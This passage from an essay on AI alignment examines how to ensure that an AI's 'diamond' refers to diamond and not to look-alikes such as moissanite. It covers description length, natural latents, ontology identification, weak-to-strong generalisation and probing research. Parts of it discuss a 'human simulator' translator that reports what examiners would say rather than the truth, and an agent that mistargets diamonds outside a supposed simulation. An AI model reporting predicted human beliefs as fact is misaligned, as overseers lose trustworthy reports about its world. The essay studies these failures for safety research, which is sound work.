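Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate whatever the stone and wherever they are. If "diamond" means diamond, the log contains 104 mistakes, made up of ten diamonds that people failed to recognise and 94 look-alikes that they called diamonds. At an error rate of 10.4%, each mistake takes about 3.27 bits to encode and each correct label about 0.16, for a total of 482 bits. If the word means diamond or moissanite, the 50 moissanites that people called diamonds are no longer mistakes, but the ten that the laboratory rejected become mistakes. That leaves 64 mistakes, an error rate of 6.4%, and the total falls to 343 bits.

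The wrong candidate, "diamond or moissanite", therefore scores better unless adding "or moissanite" takes more than 138 bits, and it takes far fewer. If the machine's model lists a million kinds of thing, naming one takes about 20 bits. The list would need more than 10⁴¹ entries before a name took 138 bits. Without a list, one could specify silicon carbide by choosing two of about 100 elements and one of the 230 possible crystal symmetries, which takes about 21 bits. More data won't help either, because the disjunction gains about 0.14 bits on "diamond" for every stone in the log, which makes up for an extra 20 bits after about 145 stones.

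The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) lists this among the well-known problems with measuring simplicity by program length. In a language with a basic word for "passes a thermal probe", diamond-or-moissanite takes one word, and plain diamond takes that word plus an exception for moissanite. The usual reply is that people who start with different languages will make the same predictions once they have seen enough data. But two candidates can predict exactly the same labels, so people can agree in their predictions and still choose different candidates.

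The candidates tie once we make the error rates realistic. A thermal probe always accepts moissanite and never accepts glass, so it makes little sense to assume one rate for everything. Allowing different rates for the laboratory and for shops and homes still leaves diamond over 100 bits behind, but allowing a different rate for each kind of stone brings every candidate to 316 bits. People apply the word to moissanite 83% of the time, which is an 83% error rate if the word means diamond and a 17% error rate if it means diamond or moissanite. Both descriptions predict the same labels, so the labels can't distinguish between them. The three extra rates take roughly nine bits to state and save 27 even for the disjunction, so the log supports this more flexible account of people's mistakes.

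Choosing the shortest of the candidates that tie on the labels does not single out diamond. "Diamond" is shorter than "diamond or moissanite", but in a list of kinds "glass" is as short as "diamond". "Glass" also accounts for the log in 316 bits if we assume that people wrongly call diamonds "diamond" 98% of the time. We could rule out glass by requiring people to be right more often than wrong about each kind of stone. But people called most diamonds and most moissanites "diamond", and few zirconias or glass stones, so this requirement selects diamond-or-moissanite.

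A different requirement does select diamond: mistakes must disappear as the examination gets better. In the last column of the table, the error rate in the laboratory can be at most 1%, while people elsewhere can make any mistakes they like. Diamond then costs 261 bits and diamond-or-moissanite costs 328. The whole difference comes from the ten moissanites that the laboratory rejected, which are worth about 6.6 bits each. (The 1% is arbitrary, and a stricter limit would widen the gap.)

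The idea of trusting good examinations comes from the normal-conditions repair, which doesn't specify what makes an examination good. The extra detail in the machine's model doesn't settle this either, because the model can predict the verdicts of laboratories and shops equally well. If we assumed the 1% error rate for shops instead, diamond-or-moissanite would win. The withdrawal test from the asymmetric-dependence repair settles which verdicts to trust. Once we use the answers people gave after seeing accurate reports, even a single error rate is enough to favor diamond, which takes 81 bits compared with 343 for diamond-or-moissanite.

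A richer world model could make this evidence easier to collect. If it represented both people and stones, it could predict which stones customers would stop calling diamonds after a better examination, including stones that no laboratory has tested. The developer would still need to ask for those predictions rather than predictions of what people say at first sight.

### Variables that two minds would share

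Lewis gave no method for checking whether one of a machine's variables is natural, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides a mathematical test for something similar. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can separate at most 32 candidates, so a child who learns "dog" from five must have had a short list of possible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask what could put the same concepts on everybody's list.

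They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. They found two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, one observable tells you nothing further about another.
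- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from any one of the observables by itself.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

In the theorem, Bob's latent is assumed to satisfy mediation too, so it has to account for everything the observables have in common. Alice's latent shows up in every observable, so Bob's latent must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob could use either the first or the second observable as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

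If we measure how sharply two chips from the same stone bend light, we can learn the material's refractive index from either chip. Once we know the index, the small measurement error on one chip gives no information about the error on the other. The refractive index is therefore approximately a natural latent, and it separates moissanite from diamond. Any agent who makes the same predictions about these measurements must also have variables that separate the two.

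Suppose we instead touch a thermal probe to each chip. Diamond and moissanite pass, while zirconia and glass fail. Either reading tells us whether the stone passes, after which the other adds no information, so the natural latent is diamond-or-moissanite. Natural latents therefore depend on which observables we choose. A customer may share only glitter and probe readings with the machine, because the customer has no expectations about refractive indices. The theorem guarantees that the customer and the machine share the shop's concept, and that a gemmologist and the machine share the laboratory's.

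Wentworth and Lorell leave room for this in *Natural Latents*, where they note that two agents who want to communicate can use words for natural latents but still have to do the hard work of finding out which words go with which parts of the world.

Natural latents also don't always exist, and interesting ones are usually only approximate. Some are partly random, meaning the observables don't completely fix their value. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) proves that whenever two observables have an approximately natural latent of this kind, they also have one that is a fixed function of the observables, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. After two other researchers found a flaw in an earlier proof, Lorell spent about a month getting language models to produce one that a computer could check. The constant was 1,771 at first, and people working on the problem soon reduced it to 96. Numerical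 searches suggest the true figure is about 2.

The difference between 96 and 2 matters in practice because, with a constant of 96, total errors of 0.01 bits in the original latent might become nearly one bit in the new one. One bit is enough to tell which of two equally common kinds a stone belongs to. Until the constant is much smaller, the proof's guarantee is useful only when the original latent is almost perfect.

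*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) applies the same idea to whole categories. A customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings another of the same kind. In the paper's explanation, both sort the drinks they can see into groups, so that drinks in the same group have something in common and drinks in different groups have nothing in common. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, so both find the same one, provided they measure the length of descriptions in the same language and share the same background knowledge.

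Diamond and moissanite are hard to separate neatly because they have similar structures, with each atom in the crystal bonded to four neighbours. Two minds could still separate them if both treated this shared structure as background knowledge, but a mind that didn't might group them together.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is designed for layered cases like this one. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that the theory allows a separate latent variable for every subset of the observations. The paper's main example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups, and the best description has variables for the groups, for the clusters within them, and for the shape that the clusters share. For stones, there could be one variable for what all crystals share, another for what diamond and moissanite share, and another for what only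 diamonds share. A concept consists of one variable and all the more general variables above it. If two models are both perfectly organised this way, each concept in one matches a concept in the other.

If the organisation is imperfect, some information can leak between neighbouring concepts. The theorem then guarantees only that one model's concept is nearly recoverable from a slightly larger set of variables in the other. A leak between the concept of diamond and a neighbouring concept could hide a moissanite from the vault's owners. Even perfect matching leaves the qua problem unsolved, because crystal, diamond and nitrogen-free diamond could all be concepts that the two models share, and matching doesn't determine which of them "diamond" refers to.

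A real network may have no single variable for any of these concepts. *Condensation and Relevance* observes that networks often spread the meaning of a representation across a whole vector, a long list of numbers. The translator would then have to match "diamond" to a combination of numbers, which need not be hard if the combination is simple. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that, for a broad class of simulated worlds, one training method produces a network in which each true underlying variable is a weighted sum of the network's numbers.

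The proof covers worlds in which the underlying variables change from moment to moment with random noise added. A stone's kind fits this poorly, since it is one of a few fixed options and doesn't change. A developer would also need a way to choose the weights. If the developer chose them to fit what people said in shops, the weighted sum could pick out diamond-or-moissanite just as well as a ready-made variable could.

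### What survives a change of physics

A machine could also have a better theory of matter than we do. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise definition. To measure how much diamond there is, one counts every carbon atom that has covalent bonds to four more carbon atoms.

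The definition easily excludes the look-alikes. In moissanite, each carbon atom bonds to four silicon atoms, so the count is zero. It is also zero for pure zirconium oxide, which contains no carbon, and for ordinary glass.

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent represents each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers tell it to count objects of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four objects of type 6. The agent considers only hypotheses in which the universe consists of these objects.

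Then the agent observes the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It has no hypotheses about nuclei, so it cannot conclude, as a sensible agent would, that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and go on counting as before. The simplest hypothesis it can find is that it lives in a universe of basic atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of basic atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It would be indifferent to the diamonds that we can see, because they contain no basic carbon atoms.

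The link between the definition and one particular way of writing down a model failed, but the definition itself wasn't at fault. Six protons still give an atom its carbon chemistry, each atom in a diamond still has four neighbours of its own kind, and moissanite's carbon atoms still have none. These relations hold whether we describe the atoms as basic objects, as protons and electrons, or as quarks and quantum fields. Yudkowsky therefore suggests searching a new model for the structure, for example for things that are made of six smaller things and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The programmers wouldn't need to know in advance which category number the machine had assigned to diamond.

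None of the changes in physics that Yudkowsky describes affects the answer about moissanite, which is good for the vault's owners. Reinikainen's proposal also holds under these changes, because the lattice will still explain the stone's other properties even if new physics explains the lattice.

However, a richer model raises new questions about borderline cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons and is radioactive. Yudkowsky thinks the answer depends on what the agent, or its makers, care about, much as chimpanzees raise the question of which features of a person we value. Isotopes can also affect how a diamond behaves. Diamonds made of almost pure carbon-12 conduct heat about 50% better than ordinary ones, so there is good reason for a model that explains thermal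 conductivity to distinguish them.

The crisp definition settles some of these edge cases too quickly. Hexagonal diamond has the same bonds as ordinary diamond but stacks its layers differently. Every carbon atom inside it has four carbon neighbours, so the definition counts it as diamond. Diamond-like carbon, a hard coating that manufacturers put on razor blades and engine parts, has a disordered structure in which only some of the atoms have four carbon neighbours. By the definition, a coated razor blade carries some diamond, though hardly any buyer would agree.

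People who have never heard of these materials have no settled habit of calling them diamond or refusing to, so the stone log doesn't show whether the word covers them. A more detailed model creates more such cases, because every new distinction adds a class that the word could include or leave out. Yudkowsky advises that the agent notice when two good matches lead to different plans and ask its programmers. The policy for lab-grown diamond is much the same, since the translator states the difference instead of choosing one meaning.

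### Long translations and short imitations

Christiano and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about purely physical mismatches, such as the atoms case. They expect the correct translation to be relatively easy to pick out, given a suitable penalty on bad translators. They also think ordinary science might keep pace with the machine here, because scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones.

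The most obvious penalty is on complexity. A human simulator has to model everything people believe about the vault and how they reason about it, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the machine's variables. For a question about diamonds, this might take little more than the crisp definition and a way to locate the pedestal. So a training method that preferred shorter translators could end up with the honest one.

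This stops working if the machine's model is large enough. The length of the human simulator depends only on the people, so it doesn't change as the machine's model grows. The direct translator may get longer with every layer between the machine's variables and the human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room, first using a model of solid objects, then one of molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step might require a more complicated translator, and they see no obvious upper limit. They concede the example can't go on forever, because the physical world is finitely complex. But they think today's networks are already intricate enough that translating them could be quite complicated.

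How serious this is for "diamond" depends on how the model grows. Adding a thousand rooms to the model wouldn't lengthen the definition of diamond, and replacing atoms with nuclei and electrons would add one definition, of carbon. The problem would be much worse in a model that didn't represent matter in terms of location and composition. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) argues that human and machine pictures of the world don't match automatically, and proposes that people decide what things there are while the machine works out what happens to them. That would help the owners with the stone they bought, but not with a new delivery.

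Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising translators that work with many predictors. A direct translator works with only one. It might check, for example, whether the machine's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other model. A human simulator looks only at the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The penalty would therefore favour the direct translator. But a human simulator could get round it by memorising what the right predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers with any other. Memorising is hard if the predictor is complicated and easy if it is simple to describe. A predictor built on physics might be very simple to describe, because all its atoms obey the same few laws. So the penalty is weakest in the purely physical case, where the right translation should be easiest to recognise.

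In comparing these penalties, Christiano and colleagues assume that people's answers in training contain no mistakes, so both translators fit the training data perfectly and only the penalty separates them. The stone log does contain mistakes. Suppose the machine models each examiner well enough to predict which stones that person would call a diamond. The candidate "whatever the examiner would call a diamond" then fits all 1,000 labels and needs no bits to encode mistakes. The candidate "diamond" needs 482 bits to encode them with a single error rate, or 316 with a separate rate for each kind of stone. An imitator could therefore be 300 bits longer than the correct translation and still have the smaller total.

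## What experiments on trained networks show

The description-length calculation shows that a translator that imitates the examiners can score better than one that reports diamonds, but not which of them training would produce. Experiments can help, because researchers have often trained networks on labels containing mistakes and checked what the networks learned. The results depend heavily on whether the mistakes are random or vary with what the labeller was looking at.

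The stone log illustrates the difference. People mislabeled 104 of its 1,000 stones. If those mistakes had been random, people would have called about 90% of diamonds and about 10% of every other kind "diamond", and a network that gave each kind its more common label would have labeled all 1,000 stones correctly. But in the log, people called 50 of the 60 moissanites diamonds, so the same network would apply the word to both diamonds and moissanites, though not to zirconia or glass. It would label 940 stones correctly, while people labeled 896 correctly. A network can therefore be more accurate than the people who labeled its data and still learn to use "diamond" for "diamond or moissanite".

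### Random errors and look-alike errors

*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, gives the general rule that label errors leave the best solution unchanged, even at fairly high rates, if they don't depend on the input. But errors concentrated on cases the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared random and look-alike errors. Khan and Misri trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. A language model had written the 2,818 training messages and their labels. Trained on these, the small model answered 86.9% of 1,065 new questions correctly. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option that earlier models were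 most likely to choose.

| Share of training labels replaced | Replaced with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | a random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | a random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | a random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | the most tempting wrong option | −7.4 |

Look-alike errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones when 20% of the labels were wrong. Each figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test questions to identify the tempting options, which may exaggerate the difference. They also point out that, unlike in their random errors, the wrong option resembled the right one and the wrong labels for each option all pointed to the same alternative. They would have needed another run that paired each option with an arbitrary wrong one to find out whether the resemblance matters.

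The experiment is quite different from the diamond case, since departments aren't natural kinds and no person labelled anything. At least 60% of the labels also stayed correct in every run, whereas people in the log's shops and homes put the wrong label on every moissanite.

### Memos filed as letters

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) studies label errors that nobody introduced on purpose. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from the files of US tobacco companies, each with one of 16 labels such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice". Researchers have used it for years to test document classification software. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years and found errors in about 10.5% of the labels.

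Many of these errors are look-alike errors. About 31% of the pages in the "letter" category had a faulty label, and 84% of those that the reviewers could relabel were memos. Larson and Leach explain that such errors follow the same pattern in the training and test pages, so a model trained on the collection learns the mistaken convention. Software for finding label errors doesn't solve this, because it checks the labels against the predictions of a model trained on them, and that model predicts the wrong labels with high confidence.

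Published scores can be used to estimate how much of the convention models learn. The highest reported accuracy is 98.8%, so that model's answers differ from the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. But about 3.8% of the pages in the collection have a wrong label when a right one was available. If the test pages are typical, the model must reproduce at least two thirds of those mistakes. Some of this may be memorization, since about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

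The effect is easy to see in scans that contain only a notice that the image is not available online. Of the 494 pages with this wording, 375 are labeled "advertisement", presumably because the missing image was one. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels. The reviewers had decided that these pages belonged to no category.

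Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the diamond case, because the mistakes follow resemblances between real things. But the difference between a letter and a memo is a convention, and Larson and Leach admit that it is often unclear. No underlying structure makes something a memo in the way that the carbon lattice makes something a diamond. Larson and Leach also based their definitions on what each category mostly contained, without trying to reconstruct what its creators had intended, so their standard for calling a label wrong is close to the majority rule.

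*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) offers some hope that better labels repair the damage. It studies the task of deciding which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses, on which standard systems had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers had a frontier language model relabel the training sentences, then retrained three of the old systems without changing anything else. The systems improved by several points on test sets that hadn't been relabelled. This is like retraining a shop's staff on laboratory verdicts, except that the new labels came from another model.

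### Weak teachers and strong students

To study how people could supervise more capable AI systems, researchers often use a small model in place of the people. The small model labels examples, and a larger model learns from the labels. If the larger model becomes more accurate than its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They usually measure it by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

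In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of nine AI agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97, which is among the best recent scores.

A high score doesn't by itself show that the student has learned the intended concept. The network that learned "diamond or moissanite" from the stone log would score about 0.42, because it closes 4.4 of the 10.4 percentage points between its teachers' accuracy and perfect labelling. With the same gap, a student that scored 0.97 would mislabel about three stones in a thousand. It couldn't have learned the disjunction if the log had 60 moissanites, as the stone log does, but it could have if the log had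 only three.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, given features such as the teacher's confidence. It then guesses the true label by combining those estimates with the strong model's predictions from before it was trained on the teacher's labels. This resembles allowing a separate error rate for each kind of stone, which left all the candidates for "diamond" tied, but here the strong model's earlier predictions break the tie. A model trained on chemistry textbooks would probably predict that moissanite isn't diamond, but a predictor trained only on camera footage would have learned nothing about the word.

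The method doesn't always work in other settings, either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, and the improvement of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own opinions well enough.

### How easily the student can copy the mistakes

Burns and colleagues (2023) started this line of work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family, and ran some of the clearest experiments on the structure of errors. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. In another, they made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels.

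They then made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question. Students recovered about 0.002 of the gap on average, compared with about 0.2 on the original questions. Training them to be confident in their own answers raised this fraction only to 0.046, whereas it had raised it to about 0.8 on the original questions. A predictor that models each examiner in detail would be in much the same position as these students, since it could easily work out what the examiner would say.

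In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger student networks copied their teacher's mistakes less than smaller ones did. They suggest that networks may have trouble fitting one another's errors, at least when trained on limited data. They caution that the result may not carry over to human mistakes, because very capable models may be good at predicting what people would say.

A teacher's usefulness therefore depends on its relation to the student as well as its accuracy. Goel and colleagues tested this across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by measuring how similar the teacher and student were before training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites their work to support the claim that a student gains more from a teacher whose knowledge complements its own. It adds a theoretical analysis in which a student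 passes on only some of a teacher's errors, so the most accurate teacher need not be the most useful. A gemmologist who sometimes mislabels stones through carelessness could thus be a better teacher than a shop assistant who makes fewer mistakes, all of them on moissanite.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers whose errors come from misleading clues. One of their four image collections shows water birds and land birds. Only 5% of the original training images show a bird against the wrong background, so a teacher can learn to rely partly on the background. The researchers had such teachers label new images for ten pairings of teacher and student, leaving out pairings in which the setup affected which model was stronger.

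When the new images had the same share of unusual backgrounds as the teacher's training images, students did better than their teachers on all four collections. The advantage shrank as Liu, Dong and Lei raised that share in the new images towards half. For a simplified model, they proved that the advantage tends to fall with the square of the difference between the two shares, and that it can disappear however many images the teacher labels. By analogy, an assistant who learned the trade when moissanite was rare might be a poor teacher for a student whose stock is full of it.

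Liu, Dong and Lei found a partial remedy, which was to retrain each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a training rule that penalises confident disagreement with the label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and on the birds it also raised accuracy in the worst-performing group. The method may not work as well for stones, because the features that make moissanite misleading belong to the stone itself, unlike the pond behind a bird, which a student can learn to ignore.

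More labels from the same teacher can eventually make the student worse. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should end up imitating its teacher perfectly, and their students often improved early in training and then got worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in large studies of language models, adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the student's advantage. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved a similar result for a small image network. When data is plentiful, the student corrects some of the labels early on, but further training can undo the benefit.

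*Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to learn when to trust the weak teacher from the teacher's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer). This works only if those activations differ when the teacher is wrong, so it has the same weakness with look-alikes as anomaly detection.

### Reading the right answer from inside a network

A network may repeat its teachers' wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. Researchers check for this by training a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

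In an early test, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers even when the models gave wrong ones. So these networks had learned both the truth and the error. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, and recovered the word both from the model's activations and by ordinary questioning. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the work to three families of models with different secrets.

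These results show that wrong outputs don't prove that a network lacks the right answer. But the researchers had put the answer there by training the quirky models on correct labels whenever Alice appeared. They also knew the right answers, so they could tell when a method had worked. A developer whose data contains no correctly labelled moissanites has neither advantage.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes two probes, one trained to separate true statements from false ones and the other to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from those they didn't. The probes gave weight to almost entirely different combinations of activations, which suggests that the model represents "people believed this" separately from "this is true". A translator would need the same separation between "people would call this a diamond" and "this is a diamond".

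The evidence is weaker than it may look. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the result shows that the probes differ but not that either detects what it is named for. The researchers also warn that their truth probe may track how likely a statement sounds.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) and Bürger and colleagues (2024) examined other probes, meant to detect truth, that had picked up a mixture of truth and sentence form. Such a probe could work on plain statements but fail on statements containing "not". Tests on plain statements alone can't show whether a probe detects truth or the mixture, just as a laboratory that has never received a moissanite can't tell whether its test detects diamond or diamond-or-moissanite.

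### The single kind, the disjunction or both?

A linear probe can't settle whether a network represents diamond alone or diamond-or-moissanite, because a probe that can detect one can usually be retrained to detect the other. Suppose a network has one activation for each of the four kinds of stone in the log, which is 1 for that kind and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads only the diamond activation detects diamond, and one that checks whether the diamond and moissanite activations add up to more than one half detects diamond-or-moissanite. With suitable weights, a probe can detect any of the 16 classes that can be formed from the four kinds.

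Real networks spread their information over many activations, but this matters little if the four kinds produce sufficiently distinct patterns. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, reported in 2024 that linear probes can read apparently arbitrary combinations of features from language models, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated things is true of a sentence. If so, someone might find a readout for "either a diamond in a laboratory or a look-alike outside one", which nobody has ever meant by "diamond". Finding a candidate referent inside a network is therefore weak evidence that a word refers to it.

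A network's own organisation might favour one candidate, but contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels, needs some further criterion to pick out diamond. It looks for a combination of activations that gives opposite and confident answers to a statement and its denial. Every class of stone passes this test, because statements such as "this stone is diamond or moissanite" and "this stone is neither" also have opposite answers.

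In practice, unsupervised elicitation tends to find whatever stands out most. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on Llama 3.1 models. They gave a model pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems and asked which was right. When they added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

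Asking for the right feature didn't reliably help. Canavan and colleagues gave the model political statements and asked whether they were factually correct. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. One type, which combined many probes, did better, but it didn't reliably solve the other problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked a model to pick the better poem of each pair. Without labels, the method did no better than guessing. "Diamond" stands out far more in a language model than a private taste in poems, but "looks like a diamond" may stand out just as much.

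Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when the training set has few or none of the cases that matter, like the trusted set without moissanites. They used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly installed harmful software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 AUROC at ranking safe sequences above harmful ones (guessing scores 0.5). A probe trained on simple, correctly labeled comparisons between numbers did better on the larger model (0.87) but worse on the smaller one (0.67).

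Researchers can break a network's activations into many features and ask a language model to describe each one. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested such descriptions on other languages, scripts and wordings, where they often failed. People checked a set of features whose descriptions had failed in this way, and judged that 92% of the descriptions at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples. A feature might similarly be described as "diamond" because it responds most strongly to diamonds, although it also responds to moissanite.

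Researchers also choose how many features to extract. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that when they extracted more features from the same network, a single feature often split into several narrower ones. A small set might contain one feature for clear gemstones, while a larger set might contain separate features for cut diamonds, rough diamonds and diamonds in advertisements. This is another instance of the qua problem, which examining the network more closely doesn't solve.

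### Do networks settle on the same concepts?

The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks become more alike as they grow, because they all approximate the same underlying reality. If all capable networks ended up with the same concepts, a developer might hope that those concepts were the right ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains the evidence for the hypothesis and criticises the conclusion that Huh and colleagues draw from it.

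Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The networks are aligned if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose as models became larger and more capable, even between models with different designs or between image models and text models.

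Gröger and colleagues (2026) objected that larger networks are also more likely to look alike by chance. For example, if a network produces several thousand numbers for each of the 1,000 stones in the log, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the stones perfectly, even if the numbers are random. When they corrected for size, much of the reported alignment disappeared. The remaining alignment was mostly local, meaning that the networks placed similar sets of inputs close to one another, so they proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

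Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment between networks wouldn't show what they represent, because measures of similarity don't solve Fodor's disjunction problem. If two networks both give diamond and moissanite a similarity of 0.9, and diamond and zirconia a similarity of 0.5, they agree completely, but their agreement doesn't determine whether "diamond" covers moissanite. The local agreement that survived the correction doesn't determine this either, since a good look-alike may well be diamond's nearest neighbour.

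A defender of convergence could accept all this and still hold that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Landau and Keren allow this weaker reading, and their argument does not count against it. It could still be useful, because a developer who knew that different networks all separate diamond from moissanite would have a short list of plausible candidates for what "diamond" refers to, as Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would provide. The developer would then have to choose from the list based on how people use the word.

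Another reply is that researchers can study how a network uses its states, as well as what the states resemble. Landau and Keren recommend this, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks a state's content depends on the part it plays in the system's successful behaviour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar view. In some language models, activations for colour words are arranged roughly as the colours are, and activations for events follow the order of their dates. Williams warns that such matches are too common to determine content on their own. They may be coincidences, or a model may match how people write about colours and match the colours themselves only indirectly, which is a version of the distality problem.

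Williams thinks a match can help fix content if the system exploits it and doing so explains the system's success at a task. For example, a rat's brain has cells that respond to particular places, and the connections between them mirror the layout of its surroundings. The rat may use these cells to plan routes, which work because the mirroring is accurate. A developer could look for something similar in the vault's predictor by altering its variable for the carbon lattice and checking whether the predicted footage changes in the right way.

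This would give good evidence that the predictor represents the lattice, but it wouldn't connect the lattice to the word "diamond". Altering the translator's inputs in the same way would show which variable its answers depend on, but a translator trained on shop labels might depend on the wrong one. Appealing to successful use also raises Agar's objection to Millikan and Neander again, since customers may be just as happy with moissanite.

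### What a direct test would involve

None of these experiments trained a network on examples in which people had misapplied a word for a kind of thing, such as "diamond", and then tested whether the network also applied the word to the look-alike. Larson and Leach's experiment with memos comes closest, but its labels are for types of document, and nobody knows whether the networks had also learned some other way to tell memos from letters.

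A direct test would start with a network shown to distinguish diamond from moissanite, for instance by predicting how a stone scratches or bends light. Researchers would then train it to answer questions about "diamond" using labels like those from the shops and homes in the log, and ask it about new moissanites. They could add laboratory verdicts a few at a time to see how many it takes to change the answers, and compare their effect with that of the same number of retractions by customers. Photographs of shrews and mice might be cheaper to use than stones. Many people mistake shrews for mice, and a zoologist could check the labels.
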